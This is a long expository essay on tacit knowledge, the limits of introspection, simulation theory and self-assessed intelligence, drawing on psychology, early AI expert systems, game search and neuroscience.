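Reed and colleagues reply that people in an earlier experiment had controlled the angle accurately when it was much steeper, so the change should have been detectable. It is harder to explain the two reports of a drop by saying the change was too small to notice, but only two people gave them. The second experiment is better evidence, because most people in it were confidently wrong about the direction of their gaze.

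Another objection is that fielders might use some other quantity, one they could report if asked. Reed and colleagues answer that any such quantity would have to track the gaze angle so closely that someone conscious of it could easily work out how the angle was changing. That is plausible, though people often fail to draw easy inferences.

If people can't state the rule, it must be stored in some other form. In 2003, Peter McLeod and a colleague built a small neural network that took the changing gaze angle as input and produced a forward or backward acceleration. They started with many variants, kept those that got closest to the ball, and combined their structures to make the next generation. After about 50 rounds, they had a network that caught balls by the same method as people. The rule existed only in the strengths of the network's connections. Reed and colleagues think the brain stores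 the rule in the same way. They also think it may be helpful that conscious beliefs can't interfere, because a fielder who ran so that her gaze went up and then down would never catch the ball.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also overestimate how well they understand how ordinary objects work. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (2024) describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question about each that required knowing how it worked, and read an expert's explanation. They re-rated their understanding along the way, and their ratings fell.

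The fall was smaller for other kinds of knowledge, including film plots, facts such as the names of capital cities, and procedures such as cooking pasta. Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, attributes the illusion to features of explanations that other forms of knowledge lack. Mills and Keil (2004) tested 48 children in each of three school years and found that the illusion about devices was already clear in the second and fourth grades.

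One proposed cause is that people confuse knowing what a thing does with knowing how it does it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) points out that everyday English encourages this confusion. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a speaker wants to know which buttons to press, not how radio waves work. Another possible cause is that people mistake what they could look up for what they know. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) suggests that scientists are prone to this too, and that it will get worse as search engines and AI systems make answers easier to find.

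Trying to explain one device also lowers people's ratings of how well they understand others. This makes the usual explanation of the fall in ratings, that people who try to explain a zip notice gaps in their understanding of zips, look incomplete. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) had 240 people rate their understanding of six devices, explain one and then rate all six again. Ratings fell for both the explained device and the others. In *The Transferability of Explanation-Induced Knowledge Reassessment*, Wilson and Marsh (2024) asked students to rate twelve household devices and explain six. The average rating fell from 4.12 to 3.40, with a larger fall for the devices they had not explained.

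People might give lower ratings the second time they are asked. To control for this, Meyers and colleagues ran two further experiments in which a comparison group copied out a text instead of explaining anything, and still concluded that explaining one thing lowers ratings for other things. So a failed explanation seems to lower people's confidence generally. That may well be a correction in the right direction, but if people never tried to explain a toaster, their lower rating for it can't come from finding gaps in their knowledge of toasters.

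People seem to judge their knowledge fairly well when it consists of steps they deliberately take, but badly when it concerns what makes those steps work. This distinction may reconcile the small drop for procedures with the ball-catching results, even though catching is also a procedure. Someone who claims to know how to cook pasta can check by running through the steps in their head, whereas the catchers were answering a question about mechanism.

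### Asking experts for their rules

In the 1970s and 1980s, AI researchers had a practical reason to care about what skilled people can put into words. They were building expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge to a narrow problem, usually in the form of if–then rules. One of the best known was MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others developed at Stanford to diagnose serious bacterial infections and recommend drugs. It had several hundred rules. In a typical rule, the conditions were the kind of infection, where the sample came from and how the bacteria had probably entered the body, and the conclusion was that a certain organism was responsible, with a stated degree of confidence.

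A programmer would interview a specialist, turn the answers into rules and run the program on real cases. When the specialist thought the program's conclusion was wrong, the two would look for a missing or badly worded rule and try again. This was slow, and by the end of the 1970s Edward Feigenbaum, a leader of the Stanford work, was calling knowledge acquisition the field's bottleneck.

Tacit knowledge is one reason it was slow to turn experts' skills into rules for computer programs. A doctor may see at a glance that a patient is seriously ill without being able to list the signs. If a programmer presses her for a rule, she may give one from a textbook or make up one that sounds right. An experiment on soybean diseases suggests that experts' stated rules may be less accurate as a result. Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky (1980) compared rules obtained from a plant expert with rules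 that a program had derived from a few hundred diagnosed plants. On new cases, the expert's rules put the correct disease first about 72% of the time, and the program's rules about 97%.

But experts turned out to be able to put a good deal of their skill into words. In a test that Victor Yu and colleagues published in 1979, specialists judged recommendations for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had made them. They rated 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, slightly more than for any of the five medical school faculty members in the comparison. Medicine is a favourable case because doctors first learn much of it in words.

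Some of the difficulty had nothing to do with tacit knowledge. Specialists were busy and disagreed with each other, and a new rule could cause errors in cases the old rules had handled correctly. The computer company DEC used a system called XCON to work out which parts a customer's order needed. It grew to thousands of rules, which staff had to keep revising as the products changed. That would have been hard work even if every rule had been easy to state. Systems that learn from examples need those examples, but they avoid much of the interviewing.

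### Moravec's paradox

Expert systems could advise on meningitis at a time when no robot could reliably cross a cluttered room. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was comparatively easy to get computers to do well at intelligence tests or draughts, and difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". This pattern became known as Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is recent, so natural selection has had far less time to refine it.

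A second explanation is about why the pattern surprises people. It goes in three steps:

1. People are unaware of the processes behind skills like seeing and walking, so these skills feel effortless.
2. Because the skills feel effortless, they seem simple.
3. Because they seem simple, people underrate how hard it is to build a machine that has them.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, argued for something close to the first step. *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names* (Minsky, 1984) gives the example of turning a corner on foot. Before you turn, you tip your body so that you begin to fall towards the inside of the turn, then catch yourself on the next step. You have to coordinate hundreds of muscles, bones and joints to do this, but you are only aware of wanting to go that way. Minsky thought reasoning was no different, writing that "just as we walk without thinking, we also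 think without thinking".

Minsky observed that people who have solved a hard problem can usually say only that the answer came to them. The process was hidden from them, but working on the problem may have been exhausting, so hidden processes don't always feel effortless. It is more plausible that when a skill feels effortless, most of the work is happening outside awareness. Learner drivers, for example, attend to every movement and find driving tiring, but both the attention and the tiredness fade with practice.

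On the second step, Minsky suggested in *The Emotion Machine* (2005) that people avoid hard questions about their minds by imagining a self that does everything for them. If you wonder how you see, you answer that your self looks out through your eyes, which makes vision sound as if it takes no work. The illusion of explanatory depth gives this some support, since it shows that people mistake familiarity for understanding. But the participants rated their understanding of objects such as zips and toasters, and thinking you understand something is different from thinking it is simple. The ball-catching studies did not ask participants how hard it would be to build a robot that catches.

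The third step has more direct historical evidence. In 1966 Seymour Papert, a colleague of Minsky's at MIT, planned to have students build a significant part of a visual system over one summer, and researchers were still working on the problem decades later. But experts have also misjudged many problems that nobody finds effortless, so this failed forecast doesn't show that the ease of seeing caused the mistake.

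Catching a ball also shows that a hidden process can be simple. The rule that fielders follow is simpler than the theories they offer when asked, and a small network acquired it in about 50 generations. A catching robot is difficult to build because it has to see and run, which the researchers left out. They gave the network the gaze angle as a number, and it "ran" by producing another number, whereas a robot has to find the ball in a camera image and stay upright while running after it.

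People also tend to choose examples, such as draughts and walking, because the contrast between them is surprising. Adding two small numbers is easy for both people and machines, and predicting next year's wars is hard for both, but nobody cites these as evidence against the paradox. If you only collect tasks where people and machines differ, you will find that what is easy for one is hard for the other. To test the paradox fairly, researchers would need to start with a broad list of human tasks, chosen without regard to what machines can do, and check whether the tasks people find effortless took longer to automate.

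In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. That April, the robotics company Physical Intelligence had announced as an advance that robots running its π0.5 model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had not been trained in, though the robots still made mistakes. The comparison seems to illustrate the paradox, since very few people could win that medal but most children can tidy a bedroom.

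Yet people recognise faces and follow conversations about as effortlessly as they do anything, and machines now do both well. An alternative explanation is that today's systems learn from examples, which are far more plentiful for some skills than for others. Developers had enormous collections of photographs and text to train on, while recordings of robots handling objects are scarce and expensive to make. Robots also have to deal with friction, breakages and worn-out motors, which don't affect a model doing mathematics. If the amount of data is what matters, robots should improve quickly as companies collect more of it, even if the people who demonstrate the movements get no better at explaining them.

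## Whether having a mind, or a better one, helps in judging other minds

Someone who cannot explain how she catches a ball can still use her skill to predict which way another fielder will run. She imagines seeing the ball from where he is standing and notes which way she would go. Simulation theory is the view that people mostly understand each other this way. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each proposed its modern form in 1986, and Alvin Goldman became one of its leading defenders.

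### Simulation and its rival

*The Mental Simulation Debate* (Davies, 1994) quotes an example from Gordon about hearing footsteps in the basement. To work out what you would do, you pretend to hear them. You don't have to pretend much else, because you already believe that the sound would probably mean an intruder, and you already find that frightening. You then make a decision as you normally would, but don't act on it. To predict what someone else would do, you also adjust for relevant differences, such as whether she is a police officer or is expecting her son home.

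Goldman set out two conditions under which simulating another person's mind gives the right answer. The person simulating has to start from the same mental states as the other person, or relevantly similar ones, and the same kind of process has to lead from those states to the result in both people. She doesn't need to know what the process is. In the same way, you can predict what a calculator will display by pressing the same keys on another of the same model, even if you don't know how either works.

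According to the rival view, called theory-theory, people predict each other by applying a body of knowledge about minds, such as the rule that people usually do what they believe will get them what they want. Supporters agree that this theory is mostly tacit, but disagree about whether children work it out from evidence, as scientists do, or are born with much of it.

Goldman doubted that people have such a theory. Philosophers who tried to write down its laws had come up with weak ones, which would be odd if everyone used them all the time. He also asked how children of four to six could acquire or represent the laws. Davies points out that the same objections would apply to grammar. Linguists find it very hard to state the rules of a language that any child can speak, but few conclude that speakers have no tacit knowledge of those rules.

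Daniel Dennett argued that simulating another person's mind really means applying a theory about it. If he pretended to be a suspension bridge and asked himself what he would do in a high wind, his answer would depend on what he knew about physics. He saw no reason why pretending to have someone else's beliefs should be any different. Heal and Goldman replied that a person is not much like a bridge but is a lot like another person, so they can use their own thinking in place of a theory.

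Frank Jackson objected that the simulator must then assume that people are alike, which is a piece of theory. But a method can depend on a fact that its user doesn't know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) compares this to salt, which dissolves because of its molecular structure and needs no knowledge of chemistry to do so. The second calculator will likewise give the right answer even if you don't know that it is the same model, though you need to know this to have a good reason for trusting it.

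Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols, who favoured theory-theory, called the two views "the only games in town" in *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, and defined them so that they could not both be true. Most researchers now think people both simulate and theorise, but don't know how much they do of each. Heal suggested that each suits different cases. If you know that a friend wants sushi and believes she can order it by calling a certain restaurant, you can simulate her decision, because her reasons make sense of it. If you know only that she has taken a certain drug, imagining yourself in her place won't help, because you need to know what the drug does to people.

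### Evidence from people's mistakes

Both theories can explain why people often predict each other correctly, so researchers have looked for mistakes we would expect under only one of them. If people simulate, they should sometimes fail to set aside their own beliefs and preferences, and they do. People tend to assume that others know what they know, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Participants made this kind of mistake when they overestimated how well strangers would match faces that the participants themselves knew.

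Young children make a similar mistake. In a test that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983, a puppet called Maxi puts his chocolate in a box and goes out to play, and his mother moves it to a cupboard. Five-year-olds say that Maxi will look in the box when he comes back. Three-year-olds tend to say the cupboard, where they know the chocolate is. Their mistake seems to favour simulation, but theory-theorists can say that the younger children haven't yet learned that beliefs can be false.

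A later version of the test produced another result that is hard to explain by simulation. Perner and Deborrah Howes found that many children could say where the absent boy thought his chocolates were, but wrongly predicted that he would say no if someone went to the park and asked whether he knew where they were. A child who was simulating the boy should get both questions right, because someone who believes the chocolates are in the box will also think he knows where they are. Davies suggests that the second question may have confused the children by asking them to imagine talking to the boy instead of being him.

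Saxe (2005), in *Against Simulation*, argues that many errors seem to come from a mistaken theory. For example, in an experiment Ted Ruffman published in 1996, a child and another observer knew that a sweet had come from a dish of red and green ones, but only the child saw that it was green. A child who simulated the observer should have no reason to expect one colour more than the other. Yet children tended to say that the observer would think the sweet was red, as if they were following a rule that people who don't know something get it wrong. Adults can also be consistently too generous or too cynical about how rational other people are. The students who expected race to affect other people's memory for faces much more than their own seem to have had a mistaken theory too.

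Defenders of simulation can rightly reply that people sometimes start from the wrong beliefs and desires, which produces consistent errors even if the simulation itself runs perfectly. But something has to determine which beliefs and desires people start from. If they choose them by applying general ideas about what other people are like, simulation still depends partly on theory.

Some of the better evidence for simulation comes from people with Huntington's disease, a degenerative brain condition. They have trouble both feeling disgust and recognising it in other people's faces, although they can see faces well enough and still know what disgust is. We would expect this if people recognise disgust in a face partly by feeling a little of it themselves. But the same patients can recognise disgust from visual evidence other than the face, so people seem to have more than one way of recognising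 it.

### Prediction without a mechanism

In *Dreams of AI Design*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argued that simulation misleads people who want to build a mind. He called simulation "empathic inference", which means using your own brain as a black box (something whose output you can see but whose workings you can't) to predict the output of another. You can find out what a contemplative person would do by imagining that you are contemplative. But this only puts your own brain into a different mode. It doesn't teach you what makes a brain contemplative, so you still can't build one.

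Yudkowsky thought that people overlook this because they can't feel when their brain takes over the work. They then add a label and think they have an explanation. Aristotle believed that the brain cools the blood and that people's larger brains therefore make them calmer and more contemplative than animals. To predict what a creature with cool blood would do, Aristotle would still have had to imagine being calm. Yudkowsky made the same complaint about saying that contemplation "emerges" from a large number of neurons. This may well be true, but it doesn't let you predict what the neurons will do next.

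He contrasted these with cases in which someone had replaced the feeling with a procedure. Suppose that your burglar alarm goes off and you fear a break-in, but you then hear that there has been a small earthquake. You stop worrying, and anyone can predict that you will by imagining the same thing happening to them. The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out how a machine could reason like this. Suppose that burglars come on 1 night in 1,000, small earthquakes happen independently on 2 nights in 1,000, and the alarm goes off if either happens and at no other time. The probability of a burglary, given the alarm, is

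P(burglary | alarm) = 0.001 / (1 − 0.999 × 0.998) ≈ 0.33

Once you know about the earthquake, the alarm is no longer evidence of a burglary, because it would have gone off anyway, so the probability of a burglary falls back to 0.001. This calculation doesn't require imagining being worried, so a machine can do it.

Chess is another of his examples. A player can predict her opponent's next move by asking what she herself would do in the same position. She may also be able to say that good moves are those likely to win, but this won't help anyone write a chess program. The idea that did help was to search through possible moves and replies, assume the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program, and pick the move whose worst outcome is least bad.

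Yudkowsky was less successful as a forecaster. He made fun of people who built a "massively parallel neural net, just like the human brain" and were shocked when nothing much happened. Large neural networks now recognise faces and write essays, which shows that he was wrong to treat understanding the mechanism as necessary for building it. Their success does not refute his main point, though, because their developers did not discover how to recognise a face by imagining themselves doing it.

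His argument also doesn't count against using simulation to predict people. Someone can predict whether a joke will offend a friend without being able to build a mind like the friend's.

### People, animals and machines

Goldman's conditions suggest that simulation should work best on other people. Two people looking at the same scene will almost certainly see much the same thing, and they will draw many of the same conclusions. They differ more in what they know and what they like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of predicting how an acquaintance will vote when one candidate seems like the obvious choice to you. You may remember what he has said or how he dresses, and try to imagine being that sort of person, as an actor would. This takes effort because you have to keep your own preferences from influencing the prediction.

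Within these limits, simulation works very well. You can probably guess what your sister would do if she heard footsteps in her basement. To predict this with a formal model, someone would first have to list everything she knows about the house, her neighbours and the local crime rate, and then say how it affects her. When you simulate her, you already know much of that information, and you use your own decision-making to work out which parts matter.

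Formal methods do better when the same few facts are available about every case. William Grove and colleagues (2000) reviewed 136 studies comparing experts' predictions about people's health and behaviour with those of statistical rules, and found that the rules were about 10% more accurate on average. But the experts were not necessarily simulating anyone, and no such rule exists for most of what people need to predict about each other day to day.

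Animals meet Goldman's conditions only in part. A dog gets hungry, as its owner does, so she can predict that it will go for a dropped sausage. But when she finds it cowering next to a chewed shoe, she may assume that it feels guilty, as she would in its place. Alexandra Horowitz (2009) tested this by having 14 owners forbid their dogs to eat a treat and then leave the room. When the owners came back, she told them, sometimes falsely, whether the dog had obeyed. The dogs looked guilty when their owners scolded them, whether or not they had eaten the treat.

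Imagination is much more useful for predicting a machine's sensible choices than its mistakes. A chess player can often guess that a program will recapture a piece because she can see that this is a good move, even if the program works nothing like her brain. This fits Heal's idea that people can simulate steps that make sense as reasoning. But Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that changing a photograph too slightly for people to notice could make a neural network label a school bus as an ostrich. No one could have predicted this by imagining themselves looking at the bus. Even a program that writes fluent English may go wrong in ways that its readers wouldn't.

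Ability also limits simulation. If a player could predict every move of a stronger program by asking what she would do, she would play as well as the program. Likewise, a beginner can't simulate a grandmaster's choice of move, but a grandmaster may be able to simulate a beginner's if she can set aside what she knows. So simulation theory gives some reason to expect more intelligent people to be better at judging other minds, at least those less able than their own.

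### Judging how intelligent other people are

*The good judge of intelligence*, a German study by Christoph Heine and colleagues, tested whether intelligent people are better at judging the intelligence of others. As Hedrih (2026) reports in *Intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others*, 198 people, 72% of them university students, watched 50 one-minute videos. Each showed a different person doing a task such as reading a weather report aloud, describing a recent enjoyable experience or explaining what "symmetry" means. After each video, they rated the person's intelligence on a five-point scale. The raters also took the same three intelligence tests that the people in the videos had already taken.

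According to RiotIQ's *The good judge of intelligence*, a summary on the forum of an intelligence-testing site, the researchers measured a rater's accuracy by how closely their 50 judgements tracked the test scores. More intelligent raters were more accurate, but the correlation was only about .21, and none of the raters' traits correlated with accuracy more strongly than .23. If intelligence and accuracy both follow a bell curve, a correlation of .21 means that the more intelligent of two randomly chosen raters will also be the more accurate about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

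The ability to recognise emotions predicted accuracy about as well as intelligence did. Judges who were more satisfied with their lives were also more accurate. Sex, empathy, openness and social curiosity made no detectable difference. The best judges relied on how clearly people pronounced their words, what they said and the vocabulary they used.

The more intelligent raters may have judged better without any special insight into intelligence, although RiotIQ concludes that "it takes one to know one". To tell whether someone has explained symmetry well, a rater has to know what symmetry is, and to notice that someone has used a difficult word correctly, they have to know the word. More intelligent raters probably know more of these things, and they may also pay closer attention through 50 videos. Many of the raters were also psychology students, who may have learned which signs to look for.

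The finding is not surprising. *Nonlinear Relationship Between Rating Accuracy and IQ*, a thesis on how employers assess candidates, describes intelligence as consistently the strongest predictor of how accurately someone rates other people. If intelligent people are better at rating job candidates in general, their accuracy in rating intelligence may just be one example of that broader ability. *A large-scale, gamified online assessment of first impressions* (2025) also lists whether the same people are good judges of everything among the basic questions that decades of research have left open.

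Most people can rank others by intelligence to some extent, whatever their own ability. Driebe, Sidari and colleagues measured the intelligence of 729 speed daters and asked them to rate each other. They rated people with higher scores as more intelligent, but not as funnier.

People can rank others by intelligence without being able to explain what intelligence is. Similarly, people could tell which of two stones was hotter long before anyone knew that heat is the motion of tiny particles. A rater who noticed good vocabulary and clear speech could do well in Heine and colleagues' study even if he thought intelligence depended on head size. So the study doesn't show whether more intelligent people are better at explaining intelligence.

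### Judging how intelligent one is oneself

People have watched themselves solve problems all their lives, but their estimates of their own intelligence correlate only weakly with their test scores. Freund and Kasten (2011), in *How Smart Do You Think You Are*, combined 154 results from 41 studies and found an average correlation of .33. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2024) updated their analysis with studies up to 2024, for a total of 36,833 people, and found a correlation of .30. Some of this weakness comes from noise in the measurements. If these measures were as noisy as the questionnaire and test of face recognition considered earlier, removing the noise would raise the correlation from .30 to only about .42.

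People do not seem to know their intelligence any better or worse than their other abilities. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 earlier analyses covering sport, languages, medical skill and other subjects. The correlations between people's self-ratings and their performance ranged from .09 to .63, with an average of .29. They were higher for specific abilities than for broad ones, and higher when the task was familiar or simple. This fits the finding in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* that people judge their ability with numbers better than their general intelligence. Everyday tasks such as splitting a restaurant bill can give people clear evidence about their arithmetic, but they rarely get such evidence about their general intelligence.

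It also made no detectable difference whether people estimated their intelligence before or after taking the test. People who have just taken the test know how hard they found the puzzles, but not how hard other people found them, and a score on an intelligence test is a comparison with other people.

Furnham and Semmelink (2025), in *Self-assessed intelligence is a self-esteem variable, not a test proxy measure*, found an even weaker relationship between self-rated intelligence and test scores. They asked 1,888 adults to rate their intelligence from 1 to 100, and the average was 76. Among the 199 who had also taken an intelligence test, the correlation was .12, which was not statistically significant. Men, graduates and people who scored high on conscientiousness or willingness to take risks gave themselves higher ratings.

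The paper's title claims more than its results support. With 199 people, a correlation of .12 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −.02 to .25, so there may well be a weak relationship. The researchers did not measure self-esteem directly, and their fullest statistical model, with personality, sex, age, education and test score, explained only about 18% of the differences in how people rated themselves.

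A weak average correlation could hide a difference between people, with the more able judging themselves well and the less able badly. Justin Kruger and David Dunning made a famous claim of this kind in 1999, after testing students on humour, grammar and logic. On average, those in the bottom quarter did better than about 12% of the students but placed themselves ahead of about 62%. Kruger and Dunning argued that people need the same skills to recognise a good answer as to produce one, so those who lack the skills can't see how badly they are doing.

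Critics replied that this pattern would appear even if everyone were equally good at judging themselves. Whenever two measures correlate weakly, people with extreme scores on one will tend to have less extreme scores on the other. Most people also rate themselves above average. Suppose that self-ratings vary as much as test scores do, correlate with them at .30 at every level of ability, and put the average person at the 65th percentile. In standard deviations from the average test score, the typical self-rating is then

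self-rating = 0.39 + 0.30 × test score

Someone at the 12th percentile has a test score of about −1.17, which gives a self-rating of about 0.03, or the 51st percentile. Someone at the 88th percentile typically places themselves at about the 77th. The weaker person is wrong by 39 percentile points and the stronger by 11, although both follow the same rule with the same amount of error. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies decision-making, reports that people with high and low scores may both place themselves closer to the average than they are.

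*Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (2025) puts the claim in a form that is easier to test, predicting that the correlation between people's ability and their estimate of it should be higher among the more able. Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski looked for this pattern in 2020 using the intelligence scores and self-ratings of 929 people. They found a nearly straight-line relationship, with about the same scatter at every level of ability, and concluded that the effect was mostly a statistical artefact. Researchers still disagree about this. The critics accept that many low scorers overrate themselves, but deny that this shows low scorers to be worse at judging themselves, as Kruger and Dunning's explanation requires.

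### Noticing one's own biases

In *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot* (2012), Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich tested whether intelligent people have a more accurate view of how their own thinking goes wrong. The bias blind spot is the tendency to think that other people are more prone to biases than oneself. The researchers described well-known biases and asked participants how likely they and other people were to show each one. They also measured participants' ability and thinking style in several ways, including the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have an answer that springs to mind but is wrong. For instance, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the answer that springs to mind is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

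In two studies, more able and more reflective people had blind spots about their own biases that were at least as large as everyone else's, and if anything larger. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) points out that in West and colleagues' data, the size of people's blind spots was generally unrelated to how they did on tests of the biases themselves. This is evidence against the explanation that more able people claim to be less biased than others because they really are.

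West and colleagues noted that intelligent people do better on many tests of bias and about the same on others, but they don't seem to be better at recognising that they, too, are biased. Readers have sometimes misread this research as showing that intelligent people are more biased. *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on an online forum, corrects a magazine article by Jonah Lehrer, titled "Why smart people are stupid", that made this mistake.

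This is less surprising if people judge how biased they are by introspecting. People usually don't notice their own biases, so when they look for them in their thinking, they find only the reasons for their views. A more intelligent person may find more reasons, or better ones. Stanovich and colleagues (2013) reviewed research on myside bias, the tendency to evaluate evidence and produce arguments in favour of what one already thinks. People typically gave more arguments for their own position than against it, and the size of this imbalance had very little to do with their intelligence.

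## How far science explains intelligence, and building it without an explanation

Psychologists can show that the reasons a person gives for a choice are wrong without knowing the real causes. Finding those causes requires a mechanistic explanation, an account of the parts and steps that produce a behaviour. None of the steps can itself require a mind. If one of them were "decide which option looks best", the account would not explain how the person decides.

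### Choosing a move without judgement

Games provide some of the clearest examples. Suppose a program and an opponent take turns removing one or two counters from a pile of four. The program goes first, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Minimax, the search method behind chess programs, lets the program find the best move without already knowing how to recognise one. The program lists every way the game could go and scores each as +1 if the program wins and −1 if it loses.

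| Program takes | Opponent takes | Program takes | Opponent takes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | | +1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | | +1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | | +1 |
| 2 | 2 | | | −1 |

It then works backwards, giving every position a value:

- a finished game is worth its score;
- a position where the program moves next is worth the highest value it can move to;
- a position where the opponent moves next is worth the lowest value the opponent can move to.

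Suppose the program takes one counter and the opponent takes one. The program can then get −1 by taking one or +1 by taking two, so the position is worth +1. If the opponent takes two instead, the program takes the last counter, which is also worth +1. Both replies are worth +1, so taking one counter at the start is worth +1. If the program starts by taking two, the opponent will choose −1 over +1, so that move is worth −1. The program therefore takes one counter.

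Someone who had never heard of the game could follow these steps, because they involve only listing legal moves and comparing numbers. The program can also skip the opponent's second reply to "take two" once it finds that the first wins immediately. In Marr's terms, the version with this shortcut is a different procedure for the same computation.

Chess has far too many possible games to list. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, looking three moves ahead for each player produces 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, sequences. Chess programs therefore stop early and score the positions they reach with a formula, which might give nine points for a queen and one for a pawn. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used a much longer formula. Its engineers refined that formula with help from grandmasters, so the machine did use some human judgement, but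 only in the form of numbers it added up.

*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses Deep Blue as an example of a fully understood machine that surpasses humans in one domain, chess. People wrote its code by hand, so they can look at any part and see what it does, but they couldn't necessarily predict its next move without running it.

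### Weighing evidence and comparing theories

The same page lists some partial successes in explaining how to reason about evidence. One is the likelihood ratio, which comes from Bayes's theorem. To compare two hypotheses A and B after seeing evidence E, you multiply how plausible they were beforehand by how well each predicted the evidence:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = P(A) / P(B) × P(E | A) / P(E | B)

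This shows what is wrong with a theory that can explain anything. Suppose your milk has gone sour, and you wonder whether the fridge has failed or your neighbour is a witch. A broken fridge would sour the milk with probability perhaps 0.9. A witch might do any of a hundred equally likely kinds of mischief, so she would sour the milk with probability 0.01. The likelihood ratio is 90, so even if you had considered the two explanations equally plausible before, you should now favour the fridge by 90 to 1.

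Other successes concern simplicity. "She's a witch" sounds simpler than the equations of electromagnetism, so we need a definition of simplicity that doesn't depend on how a theory sounds. The minimum message length principle counts the bits (yes-or-no choices) needed to state a theory and then to state the data with the theory's help. The theory with the lowest total is best. Suppose 1,000 coin tosses alternate between heads and tails, with five exceptions. If the theory is that the coin is fair, stating the results takes 1,000 bits. If the theory is that the results alternate, the rule might take 50 bits and the position of each exception about 10, for a total of about 100. The second theory is better even though it is sometimes wrong. If the tosses had been random, no short rule would have helped, and the fair-coin theory would have been better.

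In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff developed a more general version. He treated every hypothesis as a computer program that produces predictions, and gave a program of L bits a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. A witch is a complicated hypothesis under this measure because a program that predicts her behaviour would have to include something like a mind.

*If Anyone Builds It* goes too far in describing the questions of what counts as simple, and how to trade simplicity against fit, as solved. The weights in Solomonoff's theory depend partly on the programming language, and no computer can calculate the theory's predictions exactly, because no general procedure can tell which programs will ever finish running. He specified an ideal for reasoning that people and machines must approximate in ways his theory does not describe.

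### The gap between neurons and behaviour

Brain scientists have had some success of this kind too. AI100 describes a broad consensus that the chemical dopamine plays a central role in learning, and credits reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn from reward and punishment. In its simplest form, the theory updates an expectation as follows:

new expectation = old expectation + rate × (reward − old expectation)

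With a rate of 0.5 and a reward of 1 each time, an expectation that starts at 0 rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. The surprise, which is the part in brackets, shrinks from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that dopamine cells in monkeys behaved much like this surprise. The cells fired in a burst when the monkeys got unexpected juice, stopped responding to juice the monkeys had learned to expect, and fired less than usual when expected juice didn't arrive.

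Scientists have no comparable account of how someone plans a holiday or understands a joke. They know a lot about single neurons, and ordinary people know a lot about why their friends do things, but most of the steps from neurons to actions are unknown. AI100's panel wrote that it was largely mysterious how people combine information from their senses, their bodies and other people. Neuroscientists had several partly competing ideas about what makes some people more intelligent than others, including more efficient connections between brain areas and a greater ability to update predictions.

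If Anyone Builds It argues that these missing steps must exist, citing patients with amnesia who repeatedly tell the same joke, word for word. Something in the patient's brain must produce the joke reliably despite small differences in circumstances, so there should be a process to discover. That seems right, but the example doesn't show how complicated the process is.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

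Many neuroscientists hope that more data will let them explain intelligence. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this hope by applying the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a computer chip used in the Apple I that engineers already understand. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or tiny electrical switches, are connected. Jonas and Kording could therefore simulate the chip and record everything it did.

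Engineers explain the chip as a hierarchy. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by sending two numbers to a circuit that adds them. That circuit is made of logic gates, each of which turns inputs into an output by a fixed rule, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods of neuroscience would lead to this explanation.

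Neuroscientists often study what an animal or patient can no longer do after a lesion, or damage to part of the brain. Jonas and Kording did the same with the chip, using three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, in place of an animal's behaviours. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each game and draw the game's first picture.

| Effect of disabling the transistor | Number of transistors |
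|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| No game starts | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |

(The numbers add up to 3,511, so one of them must be slightly off.)

A researcher might conclude from the last row that the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas and Kording suggested this, then called the finding "grossly misleading". The chip came out in 1975 and Donkey Kong in 1981, so nobody could have designed any part of it for that game. A transistor in that row does some simple job, such as helping to add numbers, that only one game needed as it started.

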